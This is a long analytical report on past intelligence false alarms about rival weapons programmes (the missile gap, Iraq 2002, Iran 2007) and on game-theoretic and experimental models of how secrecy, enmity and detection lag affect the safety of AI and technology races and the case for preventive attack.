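In the spring of 1960 analysts reviewed about 95 places where the Soviets might have put ICBMs. They could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam. But the U-2 spy plane had not photographed large parts of the country, and launch sites might have been hidden there. Two CIA analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, therefore tried to set an upper limit on the size of the missile force. They asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles, and Inlow calculated that a force of 500 would require as many as 500,000 construction workers. Nobody had seen activity near that scale.

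Air Force leaders replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph several suspected sites, which ended the flights over Soviet territory. By August the agencies disagreed so much that they published separate forecasts of 200, 400 and 700 Soviet missiles for mid-1963.

Later that month a satellite from the secret Corona programme returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for Britain and the United States, said that the missile gap was a hoax. Analysts also learned that the Soviets were testing two newer missiles. The original missile was cumbersome and could not stay fuelled for long, and Soviet leaders had apparently decided in 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better one.

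In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet ICBM force to between 10 and 25 launchers. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) claimed good coverage of little more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. But analysts now knew that launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the test range, so photographs showing no such site were much better evidence that there were no ICBMs in the area. The Air Force still put the force at about 50 launchers. The agencies had been roughly right about shorter-range Soviet missiles, which had about 250 to 300 launchers and were mostly aimed at Europe.

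By then the American build-up was well under way. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and as president he expanded the missile programmes he inherited. Belfield cites a count of about 40 American ICBMs in 1961, ten times the Soviet number. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in a 1967 speech that the government had planned against the force the Soviets could build, because it could not be sure what they intended. He said that with better information, the country would not have needed such a large arsenal.

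In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. A year later Khrushchev was secretly placing shorter-range missiles in Cuba, within range of American cities. Historians disagree about how far he was trying to make up for his shortage of ICBMs.

### Iraq in 2002

In a joint estimate in October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, probably had up to 500 tons of chemical weapons, and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Most agencies expected Iraq to have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade, though probably not before 2007 to 2009. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

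After the invasion an American-led team, the Iraq Survey Group, searched the country and questioned its former leaders. It found that Iraq had not tried to restart its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. It also found no biological weapons, no mobile plants for making them and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons. The agencies were right about one significant point, that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge, to explain the failure. Its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) blames poor collection, badly checked sources and analysis that relied on assumptions.

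Saddam Hussein could have done more to remove the doubt about his weapons programmes. In *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), the Iraq Survey Group concluded that he mainly wanted an end to UN sanctions, which required some cooperation with inspectors. But he also wanted to keep the expertise to restart his programmes later, and to limit foreign intrusion and humiliation. He regarded Iran as the main threat and believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s. Proving that he had none left would have reassured the United States, but it would also have shown Iran that he was weak. According to RFE/RL, the group found that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether the country had such weapons.

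Saddam's government denied having the weapons, and the denials were largely true, so he was not simply bluffing. But Iraq had destroyed weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and could not prove it. When Saddam finally ordered fuller cooperation, his record made him hard to believe. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* describes an intercepted order from one Iraqi commander to another to "remove" references to nerve agents. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the order to the United Nations as proof of concealment. A Pentagon study of Iraqi records later concluded that American officials had misread Iraqi efforts to clear up the remains of the old programmes.

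Much of the evidence about Saddam's motives comes from prisoners who feared prosecution. The Iraq Survey Group acknowledges this weakness, although it checked some of the prisoners' statements against captured documents. Its finding that the weapons were absent does not depend on any account of his motives.

### Causes of the false alarms

Analysts repeatedly inferred a rival's intentions from its capabilities. Iraq had small drones that could in principle have carried biological agents, and the 2002 estimate called this their probable purpose. Evidence that Iraq wanted them for reconnaissance received little attention. An Iraqi purchasing agent had also ordered mapping software that covered the United States, which the agencies said "strongly" suggested an interest in attacking the country. The agent said he had added it by mistake while buying autopilots. A CIA analyst found that an old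 version of the seller's website supported the agent's story. Several colleagues wanted to soften the wording, but their concerns reached the CIA's director only after the meeting that approved the estimate, and he left it unchanged.

Officials who tried to separate ability from intention could seem to be hiding something. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no missile gap, because analysts now considered what the Soviets meant to do instead of what they could do. Senators then demanded to know why the agencies had changed their standard.

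Compton's 1942 warning was a worst case that depended on the condition "if the Germans know what we know". Readers who forget such a condition will treat the worst case as a finding. Repetition can have the same effect. Nearly all the intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological plants came from one defector, codenamed Curveball, who had invented his story. The WMD Commission noted that frequent reports seem to confirm one another even when they share a source. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a weapon exists, then receives a report that is four times as likely to appear if the weapon exists as if it doesn't. The probability rises to 50%. Three independent reports of that strength would raise it to 94%, but three reports from the same defector should leave it near 50%.

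Most agencies believed that Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, which analysts called a cover story. They had good reason to give the denial little weight, because Iraq would have said the same thing either way. But part of the explanation could be checked, and the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts treated the whole explanation as further deception, which meant that almost nothing could disprove their theory.

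The missile gap shows how an organisation's interests can shape its estimates. The Air Force, which ran the bombers and land-based ICBMs, gave the highest figures for the Soviet force. It also withheld its evidence for a long list of suspected launch sites from the committee reviewing them until the chairman, an Air Force colonel, demanded it. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and gave the lowest figures, which were closest to the truth. An organisation's interest in a threat is therefore a good reason to check its evidence, but does not show that its estimate is wrong.

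The WMD Commission found no sign that political pressure had changed analysts' judgements about Iraq, but it relied heavily on what the analysts themselves said. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the investigation had not examined the White House's role, so nobody could tell whether the White House had pushed too hard. The commission's evidence does show that analysts could have made these errors without any pressure.

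Earlier misses also made American agencies reluctant to trust reassuring evidence about Iraq. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered how much they had missed. In 1997 nuclear analysts estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that it had started, but would not rule it out. A later CIA review, which PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012) quotes, found that most of what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 was accurate, and that analysts had spent too little time considering whether Iraq had changed.

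### When a false alarm is a reasonable decision

A government has to decide before it knows the truth, so acting on a threat that turns out not to exist can still be the best decision, just as insuring a house can be sensible even if it never burns. On this view, critics of the three false alarms are judging them with hindsight. Belfield partly agrees, writing that the atomic scientists were arguably right to join the project given what they knew. Because he chose his examples as warnings, he does not claim that governments overestimate their rivals more often than they underestimate them.

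The argument is strongest for the German bomb in 1941 and 1942. Germany had excellent physicists and a head start, the Allies knew little about its work, and if Germany alone had atomic bombs, Hitler could have won the war. Even a small chance of that justified a large project. By 1944 the argument was much weaker, and after Germany surrendered it no longer applied. Anyone who wanted the project to continue then needed another reason, such as ending the war with Japan.

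American leaders also had good reason to worry about Soviet missiles after Sputnik. They could respond by putting missiles on submarines or keeping some bombers ready to take off at short notice, which made a surprise attack less attractive whatever the size of the Soviet force. Building many more land-based missiles was harder to justify on these grounds, especially after September 1961. The United States could have built them more slowly while its satellites watched for new launch sites. McNamara replied that the Soviets had the industry to catch up. But in 1961 the agencies expected to detect the construction needed for a rapid build-up, which would have given the United States some warning.

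The WMD Commission thought it reasonable to suspect that Saddam had kept some weapons. That suspicion justified sending inspectors back, but a war required much stronger evidence because a mistaken war would do much more harm than a needless inspection. The 3% threshold in the earlier example assumed that a miss was thirty times as bad as a false alarm. If acting means invading, a government might consider a miss only three times as bad, which would raise the threshold to 25%.

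The government also had the option of waiting. By its own agencies' estimate, Iraq was probably still about four years from a nuclear weapon in March 2003. UN inspectors had returned in November 2002, and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported shortly before the invasion that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Supporters of the war could reply that Iraq might already have chemical and biological weapons and that Saddam had cooperated only because of the threat of invasion. Those were reasons to keep up the pressure and continue the inspections, but they did not make it necessary to invade that month.

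### The 2007 estimate on Iran

After Iraq, the American agencies checked their sources more carefully and explained more clearly how sure they were. They did both in *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, an estimate whose main conclusions they published in December 2007. In 2005 they had said with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Now they had high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003, but only moderate confidence that it had not restarted it by mid-2007. Before accepting the new intelligence behind this change, they reportedly had a separate team examine whether Iran had planted it.

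Critics argued that the agencies' conclusion was misleading because they had defined the programme too narrowly. A footnote limited it to weapon design and secret work on uranium, and excluded the enrichment Iran was doing openly. Enrichment is usually the hardest part of making a bomb, and the same plants can make fuel for power stations or material for weapons. Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate in February 2008 that he would have presented the findings differently. Bush wondered in his memoir whether the agencies had been so anxious not to repeat their mistake over Iraq that they underestimated Iran.

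The estimate's defenders could point out that it did not clear Iran. It said that Iran was at least keeping the option of a weapon open, and might have enough highly enriched uranium for one between 2010 and 2015. It also separated what Iran was able to do from what it had decided to do, which the 2002 estimate on Iraq often failed to do.

Later evidence mostly supported the agencies' main finding. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003 and that only some of the work continued afterwards. Iranian documents that Israel stole in 2018 showed that the original programme had stopped in 2003, although its managers planned to continue parts of it less visibly. The agencies were less reliable on secret enrichment, which they thought had probably not resumed by mid-2007. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building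 a hidden enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and satellite images showed construction there in 2006.

The plant was not yet operating in 2007, so its discovery did not directly contradict the estimate. But it supported the critics' point that Iran could move closer to a bomb without restarting the work the agencies had counted as a weapons programme. Governments were still arguing about whether doing so amounted to seeking a bomb when Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

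## Does not knowing where a rival stands make a race more dangerous?

Game theorists have reached conflicting results on whether secrecy makes a race more dangerous, using formal models of what rational competitors would do under stated assumptions. The missile gap suggests that secrecy does add danger and that openness would make races safer, because American leaders built faster when they could not see how few missiles the Soviet Union had. But in some models, competitors who know exactly where they stand take more risks than those who have to guess. In others, even a short period of secrecy can break an agreement to slow down.

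Most of these models are about accidents, not wars. Competitors want to be first with a powerful technology and can go faster by neglecting safety. If the winner neglects it too much, the technology may cause a disaster that harms everyone.

### When rivals know too much

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that much later work on AI races builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

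A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 1, a team thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. When μ is large, the gap between two teams is usually too wide for the weaker one to close by cutting corners.

Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, and suppose first that neither knows any capability, even its own. In equilibrium, where neither team can gain by changing its choice alone, both pick the same s and each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of all cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

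s × e / μ = 1/2, so s = μ / 2e.

In the example s is 1. Both teams take full precautions and there is no disaster.

In the next case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's. A weak team knows that it will probably lose, so it has little to lose by taking extra risk. The equilibrium is s = x / (1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. In the example, this gives s = x/2. A team with a capability of 0.5 accepts a 75% risk of disaster if it wins, while a team with a capability of 2 accepts none. The average risk across all possible pairs is 33%.

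In the final case, both teams know both capabilities. When e = 1, the weaker team gets nothing if the leader wins, so it will give up all precautions if that could bring victory. The leader therefore sets its safety level, s, equal to its lead, Δ, again up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% risk, and in a dead heat disaster is certain. The average risk is 42%. In general, s = Δ/e, with the same maximum.

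The same formulas give the chance of disaster in other cases.

| Case | No capabilities known | Each knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the second row, full knowledge nearly triples the risk. When teams know only their own capabilities, a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that shrinks with the square of μ. When they know everything, a reckless winner is likely whenever the two teams are close in capability, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to μ. In the third row, full knowledge lowers the risk. With less enmity, a team that can see it is behind has less reason to cut corners, whereas weak teams that cannot see their rivals still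 do.

Armstrong and colleagues argue that the first column is relevant even though governments know a good deal about their own laboratories. AI developers know their resources, they say, but not how hard the task is or which route will succeed, so they know little about their real capability. For secret programmes, comparing the other two columns is more useful, because successful spying or voluntary disclosure would move a race from one to the other.

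Enmity is easier to change than the technology. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by the winner to give away part of its gains. If the winner gives half to causes that every team values as highly as its own profits, the teams make the same choices as they would if e fell from 1 to 0.5. In the table's first case, this lowers the risk under full knowledge from 42% to 23%. They also find that companies would rarely want to withdraw the promise after learning one another's capabilities. It is unclear whether a victorious state would keep such a promise.

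In all these cases the teams know that they have rivals. They might instead be unsure, with each team giving a probability q that the other exists. A team gains nothing by cutting corners if it has no rival, so when nobody knows any capability, now with e = 1 and μ = 1, the equilibrium becomes s = (1 − q/2) / q, up to a maximum of 1. Teams that are certain that the other exists accept a 50% risk of disaster. At q = 80% they accept 25%, and below 67% they take full precautions.

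Doubt about whether a rival exists therefore makes this race safer. But a team that wrongly believes it has a rival accepts a 50% risk when there is no one to beat, so a false alarm makes the race more dangerous. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support atomic research, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

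### When luck decides the winner

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score always wins. Real research is less predictable, and a weaker laboratory sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model but add luck. States still receive their capability by chance and choose only their safety. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is

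e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state whose k is 0.5 higher than its rival's wins 62% of the time when m = 1 and 95% of the time when m = 6. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the results approach those of the earlier model.

Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, because the weaker one cannot catch up and the stronger one does not need to hurry, but those that discover they are level cut their precautions sharply. The second effect outweighs the first only when small leads are decisive, the states are very hostile, and the range of possible capabilities is wide enough. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, disclosure reduces the risk of disaster when m is below 6 and increases it when m is above 6.

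Disclosure looks better when luck has more influence on a race, because luck reduces the reward for cutting corners when rivals are close. When two states know that they are level and a small advantage would decide the race, each has a strong reason to give up some safety. If chance matters more, the same sacrifice gains much less, so both quickly become more careful. States that cannot see each other's progress plan for a typical rival, which is usually some distance ahead or behind, so a little more luck hardly changes their plans.

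Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and high when each new version improves predictably on the last. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily and working in secret. The war is an obvious alternative explanation for the change. If they are right about m, though, openness about capabilities helps most early on and may do harm near the end of the race.

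They also match the model to four historical cases. The United States learned from the launch of Sputnik that it was narrowly behind, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite project he had given low priority. South Africa built its bombs secretly and provoked no race. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the wide gap between nuclear powers and other states is public, and most weaker states stay out of the race. The missile gap is their example of a dangerous race in which a state cannot see its rival's progress and believes it is far behind.

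That last case fits the model poorly. In the model, a state does not know its rival's capability but does know the true range from which that capability is drawn. American forecasters had the range badly wrong. The model therefore cannot represent the false alarms in the historical record, in which governments were mistaken and not just unsure.

In an extension of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the danger too, as they would if both sides ran hazardous tests during the race. Both sides then become less careful, because each bears the full loss of speed from its own caution, but that caution removes only part of the danger.

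### When a rival's intentions are hidden

A government may know roughly what a rival can do and still be unsure what it wants. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study two governments that decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Most governments would like neither side to arm but would arm if they expected the other to, while a few would arm in any case. Neither government knows which kind it is facing.

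Suppose 2% of governments always arm, and each of the others arms once the chance of facing an armed rival reaches its own breaking point. Suppose also that each percentage-point rise in that chance brings another 1.5% of governments to their breaking points.

A government first reasons that there is at least a 2% chance that its rival will arm. But at 2%, another 3% of governments would arm as a precaution, which raises the chance to 5%. At 5%, a total of 9.5% would arm. Both sides can follow this reasoning, and the next steps take the chance to 16%, 26%, 42%, 64%, 99% and, at the ninth step, 100%. Both governments arm, although each believes there is only a 2% chance that the other is truly aggressive.

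Making aggressive governments rarer does not prevent this. If only 0.1% always arm, the chain takes 16 steps instead of nine and ends in the same place. The number of nervous governments matters more. If each percentage point of danger led only another 0.5% of governments to arm, the chain starting from 2% would stop at 4%. A gap in the breaking points would also stop it. In the original example, if no government had a breaking point between 10% and 40%, the chance of arming would settle at 17%.

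In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the spiral happens because leaders understand it perfectly, whereas Robert Jervis had thought that such spirals happen partly because leaders do not understand them.

Talk can stop the spiral, even though promises cost nothing and nobody can enforce them. This is surprising, because every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, so one would expect all of them to claim to be peaceful and none of them to be believed. Baliga and Sjöström explain why that need not happen with a simplified case of three types:

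- A very tough government always arms.
- A normal government arms only if it is almost sure that its rival will.
- A fairly tough government wants to do whatever its rival does.

Very tough and normal governments send a conciliatory message, because it makes the rival least likely to arm. Fairly tough governments care most about avoiding a mismatch, so they send an aggressive message, which makes the rival more likely to arm but removes any doubt about what it will do. The rival can then infer from a conciliatory message that the sender is either very tough or normal. If 2% of governments are very tough, 5% fairly tough and 93% normal, only about 2% of conciliatory messages come from a government that will arm. Two normal governments that exchange such messages can both stay unarmed. In the full model, which has a continuous range of types, talk can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty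 to almost zero if very tough governments are rare enough.

The very tough governments still lie, and talk does not expose them. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who did not intend to respect the 1935 naval agreement limiting the German fleet to 35% of the British one. They add that talk cannot help if a government would gain by striking first even at a peaceful rival, or if governments fear that a faulty warning system will set off an attack.

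Deciding whether to start a covert AI project is like deciding whether to arm in this model, because a government often has to choose before it can see what its rival has chosen. The model also shows why evidence about a rival's intentions can be valuable even without any information about the rival's progress.

### When disaster is worse than defeat

In the models of safety above, the worst outcome for a competitor is a disaster, and a sufficiently hostile competitor thinks losing is just as bad. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow disaster to be far worse than losing. They ask when two countries would choose, out of self-interest, a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. Each country chooses once whether to pause, which slows it down but is completely safe, or race, which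 they assume carries a 15% risk of losing control of the AI. They write C for the harm from losing control, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1 and total defeat is worth 0.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds for C when two countries are equally capable and very hostile, and luck has little effect on the outcome. Below 1.6, both countries race. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, which they call a world of trust, each wants to do what the other does.

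Secrecy matters most in the middle range, because there a country has to judge how likely it is that its rival has really paused. Under their payoffs, if C is 2, pausing is the better choice only for a country that is at least 79% sure its rival has paused. The threshold falls to 48% if C is 3 and to 20% if C is 5. The more a country fears losing control, the less sure it needs to be that its rival has paused for pausing to be the better choice.

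A larger role for chance also makes a pause easier, as Emery-Xu and colleagues would expect. Doubling Roussel and colleagues' measure of chance lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. If one country is well ahead, another possible outcome is that it pauses out of caution while the weaker country races to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues' model does not include doubt about who is ahead. They conjecture that such doubt would favour a moratorium, citing Armstrong and colleagues. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a reason for caution, since in their model hiding capabilities raises the risk when luck has a large influence. Roussel and colleagues also argue, from expert statements, opinion polls and the AI summits since 2023, that governments increasingly fear losing control. That evidence may show which way opinion is moving, but not whether any government's estimate of C has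 passed 1.6.

### When cheating takes time to show

Competitors in these models choose once and cannot respond to what they see. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that continuously adjust their speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

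They compare two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both companies always go at full speed. In pacing, both advance at speed g, in step with safety research, and a company that gets ahead may wait for the other to catch up. Which pattern can last depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters strike once capability has outrun safety:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing can last.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, either can last.
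- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and permanent racing cannot.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, even after allowing for the danger. Above 1, a company in the lead would slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing behind it. Between 0.5 and 1, both would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this alone, because a company that slows down while its rival races only loses ground.

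Pacing lasts in the middle range because a company that speeds up gains no lead. Its rival sees the change and speeds up too, and both face more danger. This argument depends on each company seeing the other's progress at once. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between developing a capability internally and deploying it. Until deployment, the rival cannot see the capability, and it brings neither profit nor risk.

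Suppose a company takes six months to detect that its rival is racing, and a company doing safety research advances at half of full speed. One company secretly begins to race in January, and its rival finds out in July, when the first model from the secret effort comes out. By then the cheater has done six months of full-speed work and its rival the equivalent of three. The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap because neither company can exceed full speed. In general, the cheater gains a permanent lead of L × (1 − g), where L is the detection lag and g is the speed of a company doing safety research as a fraction of full speed. Doubling the lag therefore doubles the lead gained by cheating.

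Fudenberg and Koh compare the value of this head start, including the greater risk of disaster it brings, with the value of continuing to pace. In the middle range of hazards, pacing collapses if the lag exceeds a threshold, L*, because cheating is then worth more. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that stays constant once capability outruns safety, L* is about 0.09 units of time when the hazard is 0.6 and 0.61 when it is 0.9. The units are arbitrary, but when the hazard is 50% higher, companies can keep pacing with a lag about seven times as long.

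Outside that range, faster detection makes no difference to whether pacing is possible. If the hazard is below the lower limit, pacing fails however short the lag. If the hazard is above the upper limit, pacing can survive any lag, because outrunning safety research would harm the cheater even if nobody noticed. Evaluators who work inside companies and report on unreleased models would shorten the lag, but this would help only if the hazard is within the range.

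A covert AI project could be harder to deal with than the hidden capabilities in the model, which all come into the open after a fixed time and are useless until then. A state could secretly use a real system for cyber operations or further AI research for years. The system might also cause a disaster before anyone outside knew it existed. On the other hand, spies or inspectors might discover a real project before it is deployed, whereas in the model only deployment reveals it.

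### How people respond to a rival they can see

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and paired them as competing technology companies in a simple race. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won a prize worth £2.

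A winner who had always chosen unsafe development faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the group, of a setback that wiped out all earnings from the game. Choosing unsafe development only half the time halved that chance. The main analysis covers 338 players and 2,888 decisions.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Players analysed | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
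| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's appetite for risk in a separate gambling task would affect how often they chose unsafe development. The results supported neither prediction. The 10% group did take more risks, but they added that group after the other two, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After accounting for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in risk-taking was no longer statistically significant.

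The clearest pattern was imitation. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development roughly doubled if their opponent had just chosen it. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about a third higher for each step they were behind. That result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and was not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the pattern disappeared or reversed. None of these tests was part of the original plan, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating them as proof of causation.

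The players could see each other's choices and progress, so the experiment did not test secrecy. It supports the idea behind Fudenberg and Koh's model that competitors respond to the risks they see each other taking. It also suggests that a government may cut corners if it believes its rival is doing so, whether or not the belief is true.

### Why the models disagree

| Source | What is hidden | When competitors choose | Who suffers a disaster |
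|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capabilities | Once, together | Everyone |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Capabilities | Once, together | Everyone |
| Baliga and Sjöström | Willingness to arm | Once, together, after talking | None modelled |
| Roussel and colleagues | The rival's choice | Once, together | Everyone |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Recent progress | Continuously | Everyone |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Only the current choice | Every round | The winner |

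Differences in what rivals hide explain much of the disagreement. Revealing hidden capabilities may show that a hostile rival is very close, which can make both sides reckless. Revealing intentions is usually reassuring in Baliga and Sjöström's model, because most rivals in it do not want a race. Making cheating visible removes the reason to cheat. Verifying only that a rival has kept to an agreed limit could therefore be safer than revealing exactly how far each side has got.

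A threat to punish cheating is useful only if there is time to carry it out, so competitors who choose once, at the same moment, cannot rely on one. Timing also changes the effect of a large lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with known capabilities, a wide gap makes a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, instead models states that decide when to start using a risky technology they have not yet learned to control. If hostility is moderate, a weaker state waits until it has caught up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a wider gap raises the risk between bitter enemies. None of these models allows a state to attack its rival's programme, which would be a third option for a state that feared falling behind.

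The threat of a disaster that would strike everyone does not always make competitors careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether competitors wait. Each player faces the same loss, so the loss cancels out when a player compares waiting with going ahead. Roussel and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion because, in their model, a country that pauses makes a catastrophe less likely, since none occurs if that country wins.

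The two results depend on whether one side's restraint reduces the danger. If a government thinks a rival's covert AI project will soon produce an equally dangerous system, it has little reason to believe that its own restraint would reduce the danger. It may race even if it fears a disaster as much as a government that would pause.

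## When does suspicion make striking first attractive?

Governments that suspected a secret programme have sometimes attacked it. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and the Syrian reactor at Al Kibar in 2007. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. A government weighing such an attack has to judge how likely the programme is to exist, how much harm it could do and what the government would lose by attacking. It also has to consider whether its rival expects an attack, because a rival that does may strike first.

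### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational governments could end up at war because each fears that the other will attack out of fear. He gave the example of an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would rather let him go. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing.

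Schelling asked whether a small initial danger could grow through a "multiplier" effect, much as the fear of an armed rival spreads in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Suppose each of two governments has a 5% chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and each percentage point in its rival's chance of attacking adds half a point to its own. Each government's chance then settles at 10%. If each point added 0.8 points instead, the chance would settle at 25%, and at 0.95 both governments would be certain to attack. If neither had any reason of its own to attack, and both knew it, the chance would be zero.

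How strongly a government reacts to suspicion depends mainly on the advantage of going first. Suppose a war would do it 40 units of harm if it struck first and 100 if its rival did. Striking first is then better once the chance of an attack passes 40%. If both sides' forces could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, starting the war would be nearly as bad as being attacked first. If the harms were 90 and 100, the threshold would rise to 90%. *Air Force Magazine* published Schelling's article *Meteors, Mischief, and War* with an introduction calling for survivable forces of this kind, which do not have to be launched on a false alarm.

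The same reasoning can reverse the usual case for disarmament, because a country with a small arsenal is more exposed to whatever its rival has hidden. In *The strategy of conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling imagines a country that can retaliate only if ten of its missiles survive an attack. If each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, an enemy needs about 860 missiles to reduce a force of 200 to ten, but about 5,000 to reduce a force of 800 to ten. To make a first strike work, a country cheating on a treaty would therefore have to hide about 660 extra missiles if the treaty capped each side at 200, and more than 4,000 if the cap were 800.

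### Pre-emption and prevention

The householder who shoots is pre-empting an attack he thinks is about to happen. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability. Israel's attack on the Egyptian air force in June 1967 is the usual example of pre-emption, because Egyptian troops had massed near the border. Historians disagree, though, about whether Egypt meant to attack. The bombing of Osirak was preventive, since Iraq was years away from a nuclear weapon.

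A government considering a pre-emptive attack looks for preparations such as troop movements, and it may have only hours to decide. A government considering a preventive attack has to forecast whether a rival's programme will succeed and what the rival would do with the result. That forecast is more likely to be wrong, but the government usually has time to learn more. Leaders have a motive to describe preventive attacks as pre-emptive, because an attack is easier to justify at home and in international law if the threat is imminent.

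### When a preventive attack pays

In its simplest form, the case for a preventive attack is

p × L > C,

where p is the probability that the programme exists and would succeed, L is the loss it would then cause, and C is the cost of attacking. C includes the deaths, the retaliation and the risk of a wider war, and the attacker pays it whether or not the programme exists.

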